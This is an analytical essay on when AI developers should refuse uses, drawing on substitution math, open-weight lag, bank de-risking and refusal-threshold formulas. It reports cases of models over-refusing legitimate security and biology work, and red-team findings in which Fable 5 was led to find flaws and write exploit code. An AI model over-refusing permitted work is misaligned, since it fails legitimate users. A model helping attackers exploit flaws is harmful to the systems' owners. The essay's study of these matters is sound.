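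Klyman's 2024 survey also found usage policies hard to enforce, and Klyman warned that strict enforcement could keep out researchers and beneficial uses. More than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, used Meta's Llama 2 licence, and Meta could hardly have tracked how people used each one. The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose their usage policies to regulators and to firms that build on their models, but Klyman notes that it does not require them to enforce those policies.

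In more recent disputes, developers have cut off service or made public accusations. OpenAI decided to stop supplying Cursor. The news site Forkast reports that Anthropic publicly accused the Chinese developer Moonshot in a dispute over distillation. A White House official, Michael Kratsios, later alleged that Moonshot had carried out "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of Anthropic's Fable model. Neither cutting off service nor making an accusation required a judge to decide whether the terms were binding.

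Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures, not companies, decide which uses of AI are bad and restrict them. If a use is lawful, no legislature has restricted it. A developer that objects to such a use should therefore assume that its real power is to stop serving the customer, and that this power ends once the customer no longer needs the service.

### How much harm a refusal prevents

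Let q be the share of harmful uses that the developer blocks, and s the share of blocked users who find an equivalent service. The share of harm prevented is

q(1 − s).

Suppose 100 customers want to do something harmful, the developer blocks 90 of them, and 80% of those blocked find another supplier. Ten customers get past the developer and 72 go elsewhere, so the refusal stops only 18.

| Harmful uses blocked (q) | Blocked users who find an equivalent (s) | Harm prevented |
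|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 90% | 70% | 27% |
| 90% | 80% | 18% |
| 100% | 80% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |

With 80% substitution, making the gate perfect raises the harm prevented by only two percentage points, from 18% to 20%. Reducing substitution from 80% to 70% raises it by nine points. As the last row shows, a mediocre gate on a scarce capability can prevent more harm than an excellent gate on a common one. A developer deciding where to put its effort should therefore first ask what else the customer could use.

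The formula assumes that the substitute is just as good and that every user would do equal harm. If the substitute allows only half the harm, the 90% gate with 80% substitution prevents 54% instead of 18%, because each of the 72 customers who go elsewhere does half as much damage. Assuming equal harm probably makes refusal look more effective than it is, because the people who would do the most harm are often the most determined, and so more likely than average to find another supplier.

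There is little evidence on how often users who are refused find a substitute, but OpenAI's February report contains one clear example. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later returned and asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's models. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it used AI models that the operators ran themselves. An organization with those resources was unlikely to give up because of one refusal.

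On the other hand, OpenAI's June report covers two Chinese operations that used ChatGPT even though China has capable open-weight models. OpenAI could not determine why. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote more convincing English, or the operators found it convenient. Either explanation suggests that some users see a difference between the models, and that refusing those users would have some effect.

American and British government testers also found a gap in hacking ability between Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and the best American models. Their results, published by the US standards agency NIST, show that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 was therefore a poor substitute at the time for someone who needed to finish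 the attack.

### When refusal only buys time

If no available model can replace the one that refuses, the customer can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting the days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were between two and six months behind when they came out.

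How far open models lag depends on the measure. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index of general capability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in hacking. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, finds a lag of roughly four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones, probably because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. The private tests may therefore be a better guide to how a model performs on unfamiliar work.

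A developer that refuses a use requiring the newest capabilities can therefore expect to delay it by two to ten months, if no other company helps sooner. The delay may be a little longer for individuals, because Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes and few people could run it at home. A company or government could run it on machines with no internet connection.

Many lawful uses do not require the newest capabilities. Matching phones to home addresses is routine data analysis, and a customer can already download a model that will help with it. A developer that refuses this work does not delay it, no matter how far open-weight models lag on harder tasks.

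The value of a delay depends partly on the harm. If a security service wants to watch a group of dissidents continuously, a three-month delay spares them three months of surveillance, even if the service eventually succeeds. A delay can also last until the opportunity for harm has passed, as when a campaign to mislead voters is not ready until after the election. But if someone wants to steal a database, a delay only postpones the theft unless the owner uses the time to protect the database.

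Suppose defenders repair 10% of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. A three-month delay gives them time to repair about 27% of the systems, and a six-month delay about 47%. If they repair nothing, both delays help very little. The delay also has to come at the right stage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. Delivering the fixes faster would have prevented this, but refusals by closed developers could not have, because anyone can download GLM 5.3.

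Three or four months is also a short time for a legislature to draft, debate and pass a bill. If a developer refuses a use to give lawmakers time to act, open-weight models will often catch up before a law passes.

However, a developer can renew the delay by refusing the same use in each new model, which can keep the refused customer several months behind the frontier for as long as the lag lasts. This is most valuable in a contest, such as that between software attackers and defenders, if the defenders can get the newest model through tiered access.

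### Limits that travel with the model

A developer that releases its model's weights has to set its limits before the release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that once people have copied the files, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards.

Moonshot announced its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company had noticed that the model became better at attacking software as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

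It then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Each had three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The unrestricted version succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released model on 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

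The effect is even smaller because users can switch models. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test, so someone who wanted the best free hacking model could use it instead of Kimi. Moonshot's restraint therefore lowered the best score available to that person from 90.5% to 85.7%, a drop of 4.8 points, which is about half the 9.5-point drop in Kimi's own score.

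Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, it said the model remained behind proprietary ones that had been public for at least three months. By that standard, a developer can release a model that could do harm, as long as it gives attackers nothing new. But each developer can then justify its release by pointing to other developers' models. If every company releases a model slightly weaker than the best one already available, the capability spreads to many more people even though no company extends the frontier.

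It is also unclear how much Moonshot was adding to the law rather than anticipating it. AsiaOne reports that a week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering software flaws.

Unlike a usage policy, removing training data works without a court or anyone watching the user. But it doesn't distinguish between users, so a hospital checking its own old software gets the same weakened model as a criminal. It may not be permanent either, because Henderson and Lemley found no reliable way to prevent harmful changes to a model once its weights are public. It also suits only harms that depend on a skill that can be separated from the rest of what the model learns. Moonshot could remove exercises in attacking software and keep the rest of its coding material, but a developer that objected to tracking people through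 their phones would have to remove much of what a model learns about maps, addresses and databases, and few customers would want the resulting model.

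## What banks' retreat from risky customers shows about refusing too much

Banks have ended relationships with whole classes of customers because some of them might be laundering money, a practice bankers call de-risking. Most of the people they cut off had broken no law, which makes de-risking a useful comparison for AI developers. A developer that weakens its model for everyone also restricts honest users along with criminals.

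### How a correspondent bank becomes a gatekeeper

A small bank in Fiji probably has no account at a German bank, so it cannot pay a German supplier directly. It keeps an account with a large international bank, which makes the payment for it. The large bank is called the correspondent and the small one the respondent. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) explains that correspondents also provide letters of credit, which protect exporters and importers who do not trust each other to deliver or pay. Few banks do this work, and the five largest American banks hold 92% of all American trade finance claims.

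A correspondent can therefore stop a launderer from moving money abroad by refusing the payment or closing the respondent's account. International standards require it to check its customers and to identify everyone involved in a cross-border payment. American law also requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and, since 1996, any activity they find suspicious. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, notes that the law leaves "suspicious" vague on purpose. Launderers avoid the $10,000 rule by splitting a large deposit into several small ones, but they can't easily do the same with a rule whose limits they don't know.

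The correspondent bank sees payments from the respondent bank's customers but doesn't deal with those customers directly, so it usually has to trust the respondent to know who they are.

### Letting too much through

Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, abused this trust. Its Estonian branch attracted customers from Russia and elsewhere by promising that they could move large sums with little oversight. According to Orrick's *Danish financial institution fined $2 billion for anti-money-laundering compliance failures* (2022), Danske misled its American correspondent banks about its controls against money laundering and its ability to monitor transactions. The journalist Sarah Lynch reports that American banks processed $160 billion for these customers, and that Danske knew of illicit transactions by February 2014. The fraud continued until 2016. Danske pleaded guilty in 2022 and forfeited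 about $2 billion.

HSBC had itself failed as a gatekeeper. Courthouse News reported in 2012 that, according to prosecutors, the bank's conduct had helped criminals launder at least $881 million of drug money through the American financial system. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid another $665 million in civil penalties, together more than twice the drug money prosecutors had identified. In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas received a much larger penalty of $8.9 billion for violating American sanctions. It had set aside only $1.1 billion for legal costs.

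These penalties alarmed many banks, but apparently not TD Bank. Between January 2014 and October 2023 it failed to update its controls for known risks. The Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* attributes this partly to a "flat cost paradigm", under which executives prioritized holding down spending. ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, reports that one drug-trafficking group bribed TD employees and laundered more than $470 million. TD pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

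### Refusing too much

While TD was serving traffickers, other banks were closing the accounts of respondent banks abroad. The CPMI, a committee hosted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses payment messages to count active correspondents (CPMI 2023). It counts a bank once for each country pair in which the bank is active. The table gives its figures for payments sent from several regions.

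| Region | Change in active correspondents, 2011–22 | Number in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia | −63% | 564 |
| Polynesia | −54% | 292 |
| Caribbean | −52% | 1,596 |
| South America | −51% | 2,330 |
| Northern Europe | −36% | 18,427 |
| Western Africa | −23% | 2,216 |
| Northern America | −19% | 8,709 |

The annual series ends with 2022, and a BIS official was still using it in October 2025, so it is hard to tell whether banks have kept retreating since 2022.

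Fear of money laundering cannot explain the whole decline. Northern Europe lost a larger share of its correspondents than Western Africa did, though few bankers consider a country like Sweden riskier. Some relationships probably ended because banks merged or found cheaper ways to send money. But the decline sped up after the large penalties, with Africa losing 0.5% of its correspondents in 2012 and 5.8% in 2016. Borchert and colleagues asked 91 respondent banks in 28 economies why they had lost services. The most common answers were that the business did not justify the cost of the extra checks (37%) and that correspondents had left because of stricter enforcement (32%). Only 3% cited lower demand from their own customers.

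Suppose a correspondent bank earns $200,000 a year from a small respondent bank and spends $50,000 checking its payments. After enforcement tightens, the checks cost $120,000, and the correspondent estimates that it has a one in 10,000 chance each year of a $1 billion fine, or an average cost of $100,000 a year. The account now loses $20,000 a year, so the correspondent closes it. A respondent that brings in $2 million would keep its account even if it were just as risky. The small respondent's customers may lose far more than $20,000 when the account closes, but the correspondent doesn't bear that loss.

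Small countries are therefore likely to lose service first, because banks can spread the cost of the checks over only a few payments. These countries also have fewer correspondents to spare. Northern Europe still had more than 18,000 after losing a third of them, while Polynesia had fewer than 300. Melanesia lost 76% of its correspondents for dollar payments.

The volume of cross-border payments rose while the number of correspondent banks fell (Smets, 2025, *Cross-border payments*). But BIS researchers found that payments cost more in countries with less access to correspondents, and banks that kept their access told Borchert and colleagues that they were paying an average of 35% more for it in 2019 than in 2017. Migrants sending money home pay some of this added cost. In early 2025, sending $200 abroad cost an average of $13, or 6.5%, though part of that was for currency conversion and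 other charges.

The US Treasury's 2023 strategy on de-risking similarly identified profitability as the main factor in banks' decisions, with the cost of compliance as one influence on profitability. It found that the most affected customers were small and medium-sized money transmitters, charities working in dangerous places, and foreign banks that send few payments. A charity taking money into a war zone needs a lot of checking and brings its bank little income, even though its work may be lawful. The Treasury proposed more consistent supervision and suggested looking for ways to give charities and money transmitters longer notice before a bank closes their accounts.

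Huang adds that the checks can hurt charities and activists even when banks keep them as customers. Authoritarian governments can use the information banks collect to find out who supports their opponents, and donors who fear this may stop giving.

### What lost relationships did to exporters

The best evidence on the harm from de-risking comes from Borchert and colleagues, who studied exporters in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia, Hungary and Turkey. They surveyed local banks to learn which had lost correspondent banks and when, then compared exporters near the affected banks with similar exporters elsewhere, before and after the loss. This method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed, so permanent differences between the groups do not distort the result. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if no correspondent bank had left.

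*The impact of de-risking by correspondent banks on international trade* (IPP Media, 2024), a column by Borchert and De Haas, gives later results that compare firms according to their main bank. When that bank lost a correspondent, the chance that a firm continued to export fell by 5.2 percentage points in the short term and 19.8 points after four years. By then, affected firms' export revenues were 57% lower than those of similar firms. Some made up the loss by selling more at home, but many shrank, laid off workers or closed. Small and young firms suffered most, as did firms whose bank had few correspondents to begin with.

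Correspondents chose which banks to leave, and they may have left those whose customers were already heading for trouble. The 2023 version of the study offers some evidence against this. Its main method showed no significant difference in export trends before the loss. A second method showed that the affected firms had been doing slightly better, which would not explain the result.

Some of the lost exports may never have existed, because launderers often move money by overstating invoices. If a firm bills a foreign partner $1 million for goods worth $600,000, stopping the fraud removes $400,000 of recorded exports without harming real trade. But ending false invoices would not by itself reduce employment, and in the 2023 version, which compared towns, exporters in affected towns had 3.3% fewer workers than similar firms within a year and 11.8% fewer after four years. A good deal of the lost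 trade was therefore probably real.

The study measures the harm de-risking caused but not its benefits. Even a 57% fall in some firms' exports could be worth accepting if de-risking prevented enough crime.

### How heavy fines can make reports useless

A bank that keeps a suspicious customer can still report that customer. Takáts shows that a large fine for failing to report can lead banks to file so many reports that the reports no longer help the police. He calls this "crying wolf".

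In his model, a share α of transactions are money laundering. The bank examines each one and forms a suspicion, or none, which is correct with probability δ. When the bank is suspicious, the chance that the transaction really is laundering is

αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)].

Suppose that 2% of transactions are money laundering and that the bank judges both laundering and legal transactions correctly 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 transactions, 20 are laundering, and the bank suspects 18 of them. It also suspects 98 of the 980 legal ones. A transaction the bank suspects therefore has a 15.5% chance of being laundering, and one it doesn't suspect has about a 0.2% chance.

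The bank then decides what to report. It knows more than it can fit into a short report, so the government sees only whether it filed one. The government fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report, but there is no fine for reporting an innocent customer. Suppose a report costs $50 to file and the government investigates one in ten unreported transactions. Once the fine exceeds about $3,200, it is cheaper for the bank to report a suspicious transaction than to risk the fine. Once the fine exceeds $221,000, it is cheaper to report the unsuspicious ones too, so the bank reports all 1,000.

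Now suppose investigators have time for 116 cases. With a fine of $10,000, the bank sends them 116 reports, and they catch 18 launderers. With a fine of $300,000, it sends 1,000 reports. Investigators then have to pick 116 at random and will catch about two launderers, so they gain almost nothing from what the bank knows.

Becker's theory recommends large fines because they discourage crime cheaply. Takáts argues that this is wrong for banks that are honest informants, because they aren't committing the crime and a heavier fine only changes what they report. He recommends lower fines, and a fee for each report to discourage unnecessary ones. He also concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate it more often, which already makes a bank that didn't report it more likely to be fined.

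American experience up to 2006 seemed to fit this argument. Fines rose, banks filed more reports, and prosecutions for money laundering fell, although estimates of the amount laundered stayed roughly level. Regulators complained of "defensive filing", and one bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. But prosecutions might have fallen for other reasons, such as prosecutors focusing on other crimes.

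Evidence from Italy points the other way. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) also used difference-in-differences to compare banks' reports before and after inspections. Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then took some action, and the increase was not limited to poor reports.

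The two findings are compatible. In the example, raising the fine from $1,000 to $10,000 makes a bank that reported nothing start sending useful reports, and only a much larger fine makes it report everybody. Italian banks may have been under moderate enough pressure that a little more helped. The theory gives regulators a reason not to press too hard, but they cannot use it to work out how much pressure is too much without good estimates of how often banks are right and how often investigators find what banks miss.

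### How competition can make every gatekeeper too strict

Huang describes how competition can also lead to too much gatekeeping. A gatekeeper that tightens its checks reduces its own risk by driving some wrongdoers to its rivals, but those wrongdoers still do harm. The rivals, now facing more wrongdoers, tighten their checks too.

Huang illustrates this with two auditors, each choosing between low and high scrutiny. Half of their clients are honest and half are fraudulent. Each successful fraud does $800 of harm, for which the auditor is liable.

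| | Low scrutiny | High scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the auditor, per client | $50 | $110 |
| Cost to the client | $60 | $110 |
| Share of frauds caught | 50% | 75% |

For one honest client and one fraudulent one, low scrutiny costs $220 in checks and lets through $400 of harm on average, a total of $620. High scrutiny costs $440 and lets through $200 of harm, a total of $640, so low scrutiny is slightly better for society.

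At first both auditors use low scrutiny. Each charges $250 per client, $50 for the work and $200 for the average liability. An honest client also has $60 in costs of its own, so it pays $310 in all. Then one auditor moves to high scrutiny. The fraudulent clients prefer the lax auditor, because their fraud is more likely to go undetected there. The strict auditor is left with honest clients, so it has no liability to cover and can charge $110. An honest client now pays $220 in all, including its own costs, so every honest client switches to the strict auditor.

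The lax auditor has only fraudulent clients left, and its average liability doubles to $400 per client. To win back honest clients, it has to become strict too. Fraudulent clients then have no reason to prefer either auditor, so they divide between the two again. Both auditors now charge $210, and an honest client pays $320 in all, $10 more than at the start. Neither auditor can relax its checks, because the first to do so would attract all the fraudulent clients.

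If each fraud did more than $880 of harm, though, high scrutiny would be better for society, and competition would have pushed the auditors in the right direction. Huang's argument shows that competition can make gatekeepers too strict, but not that any particular group of them is. It also assumes that checks burden wrongdoers more than honest customers, which may be untrue of banks. A professional launderer can hire a lawyer to prepare convincing documents and a village exporter probably cannot, so tighter checks could drive away the exporter while keeping the launderer.

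Huang's example of displacement is that banks left Caribbean countries when they could have stayed and gained market share. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that small accounts no longer earned enough to cover the cost of checking them. That explanation does not depend on rivalry between banks, and it is closer to what respondents told Borchert and colleagues.

The claim that refused customers go elsewhere has better support. Huang notes that people whom large banks suspect of laundering money may turn to smaller money-service firms. Benoît Cœuré, then chair of CPMI, warned in 2019 that losing correspondent banks might push people towards "shadow" payment services such as cryptocurrencies. One possible result of such displacement can be seen at Danske's Estonian branch, where customers looking for a lax bank found one that gave them access to the stricter banks.

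### Whether laundering fell

All this effort might be worthwhile if it reduced laundering, but nobody has a reliable measure of it. In 2001 the FBI put the worldwide total between $600 billion and $1.5 trillion a year, a range so wide that a drop of a third might have gone unnoticed.

Researchers therefore use indirect measures, which are easy to interpret in opposite ways. A fall in prosecutions could mean that fewer people laundered money or that investigators caught fewer of them. Borchert and colleagues think that high fines have prevented sanctions violations since the BNP Paribas case, while fines for breaking anti-laundering rules have kept rising. That rise might also mean either that banks ignored the earlier penalties, as TD did, or that regulators began to catch conduct they used to miss.

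Critics point to the cost of compliance. *Why anti-money laundering policies are failing*, from the free-market think tank ECAEF, cites estimates that banks worldwide spent $274.1 billion on it in 2022, up 28% in two years. That figure does not show that the spending failed. Supporters can cite Italy, where inspections led to more reports, and the additional reports were not just worse ones. But someone still has to investigate a good report, and the launderer may use another bank next time.

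The evidence for the policy is therefore too weak to justify its cost, but it doesn't prove that the policy failed. It is clearer that a system can wrongly refuse some customers while wrongly accepting others. TD served drug traffickers for years, while banks serving honest exporters in other countries lost their correspondent banks. Making every bank stricter would not have corrected both mistakes, because banks also needed to get better at distinguishing honest customers from criminals.

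### What carries over to AI developers

Most AI developers face no fines like those imposed on HSBC or TD, so the "crying wolf" model does not fit them well. A developer has little reason to flood the police with reports if nobody fines it for silence, and lawful uses involve no offence to report. But something similar could happen inside a company if managers blame the safety team for every misuse it misses but never for a false alarm. The team would set its automatic warnings to go off at almost anything. Staff would then have too many warnings to read and would struggle to find the serious ones.

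Bad publicity could also make a developer too cautious. A newspaper is more likely to report that a model helped a stalker than that it refused to help a student. But bad publicity is a smaller and less certain penalty than a billion-dollar fine, and losing customers over needless refusals gives the developer a reason to refuse less.

Huang's displacement argument partly applies to AI developers. A developer may tighten its rules so that the next scandal involves a rival's model, and the rival may respond in kind. Open-weight models weaken this race to tighten rules, because refused users can turn to them instead of to a rival's service. The race is more likely over capabilities that only a few closed developers offer, such as the most advanced hacking. Refusals prevent the most harm in those cases, but they also do the most damage to honest customers. If a developer wrongly blocks 100 honest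 customers, all 100 lose the service when no equivalent exists, compared with 20 when the other 80 can find one elsewhere.

The cost of checking small customers is the part of the banks' experience that applies best to AI developers, because it gives them a reason to turn customers away even without the threat of a fine. Suppose a developer offers a restricted biology model only to customers it has checked, and each check costs $500. The check is worthwhile for a drug company spending $1 million a year, but not for an independent researcher spending $200 or a small clinic in a country whose documents the developer's staff cannot read. The developer may exclude such customers without judging them dangerous. Counting refused requests would miss most of them, because people who cannot get an account cannot send requests.

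AI developers can also end up relying on another company's word, as Danske's correspondent banks did. A developer that sells its model through another company's product may have to rely on that company's account of who the users are and how it supervises them. If that company also runs the model on its own servers, the developer may have little more than a promise that the model is being used as agreed.

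Banks are trying to make compliance checks cheaper. Smets explains that every bank in a payment chain now repeats much the same work. In the BIS's Project Mandala, the sender's bank checks a payment once against all the rules that apply and issues a proof that the other banks can verify. AI developers could similarly agree to accept one another's verification of a researcher or a clinic, which would make small customers more worthwhile to serve. They would need to share approvals without sharing refusals, or one developer's mistaken refusal could shut an honest customer out everywhere.

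## Setting the point at which an AI developer should refuse

When deciding whether to refuse a request, an AI developer can consider what the user would lose, which a correspondent bank doesn't do when it decides to close a small account. The developer can weigh the chance of failing an honest user against the chance of helping a harmful one.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a request has a harmful purpose, B the value lost if the developer refuses a legitimate user, H the harm if it serves a harmful one, and s the share of harmful users who would succeed elsewhere. A refusal costs (1 − p)B on average. After allowing for substitution, it prevents pH(1 − s) of harm. The developer should refuse when the harm prevented exceeds the value lost, which happens when

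p > B / (B + H(1 − s)).

Harmful requests are rare, so even a good filter flags mostly legitimate requests. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, so only 0.94% of the 10,094 flagged requests are harmful.

Assume nobody can get the same help elsewhere (s = 0) and refusing legitimate users costs them $100 each. If a harmful request would do $1 million of damage, the threshold is 0.01%. The developer should then refuse everything the filter flags, even though more than 99% of the people it turns away are legitimate. If the damage would be $5,000, the threshold is 1.96% and refusal does more harm than good, because it prevents $475,000 of damage but costs legitimate users $999,900.

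The developer could also ask flagged users to prove who they are. Suppose each check costs $5 and deters 80% of harmful users and 5% of legitimate ones. The table compares checking flagged users with serving everyone.

| Response to flagged requests | Net benefit if a harmful request does $5,000 of damage | Net benefit if it does $1 million of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Serve them all | $0 | $0 |
| Check identity | $280,000 | $75.9 million |
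| Refuse them all | −$525,000 | $94.0 million |

The check is the best choice when the damage is small, but refusal is better when the damage is large, because the 19 harmful users who pass the check would then do $19 million of damage.

Substitution weakens the case for refusal only if harmful users find alternatives more easily than legitimate users do. If 80% of harmful users could succeed elsewhere, the threshold in the $5,000 case would rise from 1.96% to 9.1%. If 80% of legitimate users could also find an equivalent, their average loss, B, would fall to $20 and the threshold would return to 1.96%. Harmful users may often find alternatives more easily, because a hospital's security team might need permission to install an unfamiliar open-weight model and a criminal would not.

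### Choosing how strict to be

Whether a developer should make its filter stricter depends on what share of the extra requests it would flag are harmful. Suppose a stricter setting catches 98 of the 100 harmful requests and wrongly flags 3% of the legitimate ones. Compared with the old setting, it catches three more harmful requests and flags 19,998 more legitimate ones, so only 0.015% of the extra requests are harmful. If a harmful request does $500,000 of damage, the threshold for refusing is 0.02%, and the change isn't justified. It prevents $1.5 million of damage but costs legitimate users $2 million. A developer that looked only at the average would miss this, because 0.33% of all 30,095 flagged requests are harmful, which is above the threshold.

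Anthropic chose a very strict setting for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, is available only to customers Anthropic has vetted. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably benign. This "safety margin" makes the classifiers less likely to miss a harmful request and limits what users gain from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around the safeguards. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

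A large margin makes sense if H is large enough, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. But the right policy depends almost entirely on how likely a single answer is to decide whether an attack succeeds, and nobody can measure that chance well. Suppose a biological attack would do $10 billion of damage, and refusing a legitimate biologist costs $20 because a weaker model answers instead. If H is the full $10 billion, the threshold is one in 500 million, and the developer should refuse almost any question about biology. But a single answer rarely makes the difference, and if it does so one time in a million, H is $10,000 and the threshold is about one in 500.

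*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes splitting the judgement into five parts. Two concern the potential harm of a request, two concern its benefit to defenders, and the fifth, technical complexity, affects both. One part, how often legitimate users are likely to make such a request, helps in estimating p. The developer still has to guess, but the split lets critics identify which guess they disagree with.

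The formula is less useful when the purpose is known and people disagree about whether it is harmful. If an agency openly asks for help analysing purchased location records, the developer has no hidden purpose to estimate. A developer that enters a large H has assumed that the use is harmful, which is the point in dispute.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

The 1% false-flag rate in the example was an assumption. Researchers estimate real rates by giving models harmless prompts that look dangerous and counting the refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program.

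*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two early collections of prompts that test for over-refusal. XSTest has 250 safe, handwritten prompts, and its creators found that models often refused because of particular words, regardless of what the sentence meant. OR-Bench expanded the method to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. These older tests now reveal little about leading models, which have little room left to improve on them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal tests close to saturated.

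Even so, over-refusal may persist. The same study logged blocks by developers' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals, and Fable's restrictions depend heavily on classifiers. When one of these classifiers blocks a request, a weaker model usually answers instead, so a simple count of refusals would record the request as a success.

Newer tests use specialist work. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models systematically refused legitimate requests that contained security terms, because attackers use the same words. The students were clearly entitled to the models' help because they were competing as defenders, but this is hard to establish for ordinary users. Because the prompts came from defenders, the study cannot measure how much harm models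 prevent by refusing the same requests from attackers.

Telling a model that you have authority may not help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models that organizations can run on their own computers, and found that mentioning legal authority unexpectedly increased refusals in criminal-law work. It cites a cybersecurity study that found a similar result when prompts explicitly stated authorization. Anyone can type that they have permission, so the claim should barely change p. Refusing more often in response to the claim makes sense only if harmful users make it more often than honest ones.

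*RefusalBench* (2026) covers 19 models and 141 prompts about biological research. According to its subtitle, refusal rates misrank leading models. A model with a low rate may be good at recognizing legitimate work, or it may answer anything. To help tell these apart, the benchmark includes 15 further prompts that a well-designed model should refuse at least 95% of the time. These are fairly easy cases, because the researchers left out any defensive, diagnostic or therapeutic purpose, which a careful attacker would include. For these prompts, they also searched only the first 600 characters of each reply for refusal phrases, so they could have missed a reply that began helpfully and then withheld the important part.

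Some models still refuse many harmless requests. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of those in *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of models that accept speech. The rates changed with the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, so each figure applies only to the instructions used in that test. Researchers also chose the requests because they sound alarming, and ordinary users would see far fewer refusals.

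Developers can measure refusals in real use, but they choose what to publish. Verdict reports that, according to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and an average over all users can hide a high rate among specialists. If one user in 50 is a biologist, the safeguards could interrupt every biologist's session and still add only two percentage points to the overall rate.

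Anthropic later reported percentage improvements without giving the starting rates. In August it said that an update had cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* made a narrower claim, describing the 85% as a reduction for benign questions about elementary biology and medicine. The announcement also reported a 60% reduction for cybersecurity, described once as a fall in false positives and once as a fall in all interventions per session for users of Anthropic's coding tool. Part of that fall came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to search for software flaws, which would reduce interventions even if the filter were no more accurate.

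Comparing the scores of Fable and Mythos gives a better idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance, because the underlying model is the same. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. On a test of scientific computing, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic lists only the Mythos score for its cybersecurity and protein-design tests, where the gap is probably widest.

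### What refusals cost legitimate users in 2026

Anthropic's safeguards denied security workers some of the help they most wanted. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". Those models still review code and fix known flaws, but they may refuse to confirm that a flaw is exploitable or to help with penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses.

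A refusal can fail the threshold test and still have a reason behind it, as happened in June. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded on 12 June with export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended both models for everyone.

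Anthropic then found that many weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. That puts s close to 1, so blocking the technique would prevent almost no harm. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked it in more than 99% of cases, and admitted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding. Blocking the technique was a mistake if each request is judged separately. But the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and if the classifier helped persuade it to do so, honest users would otherwise have had no access to Fable.

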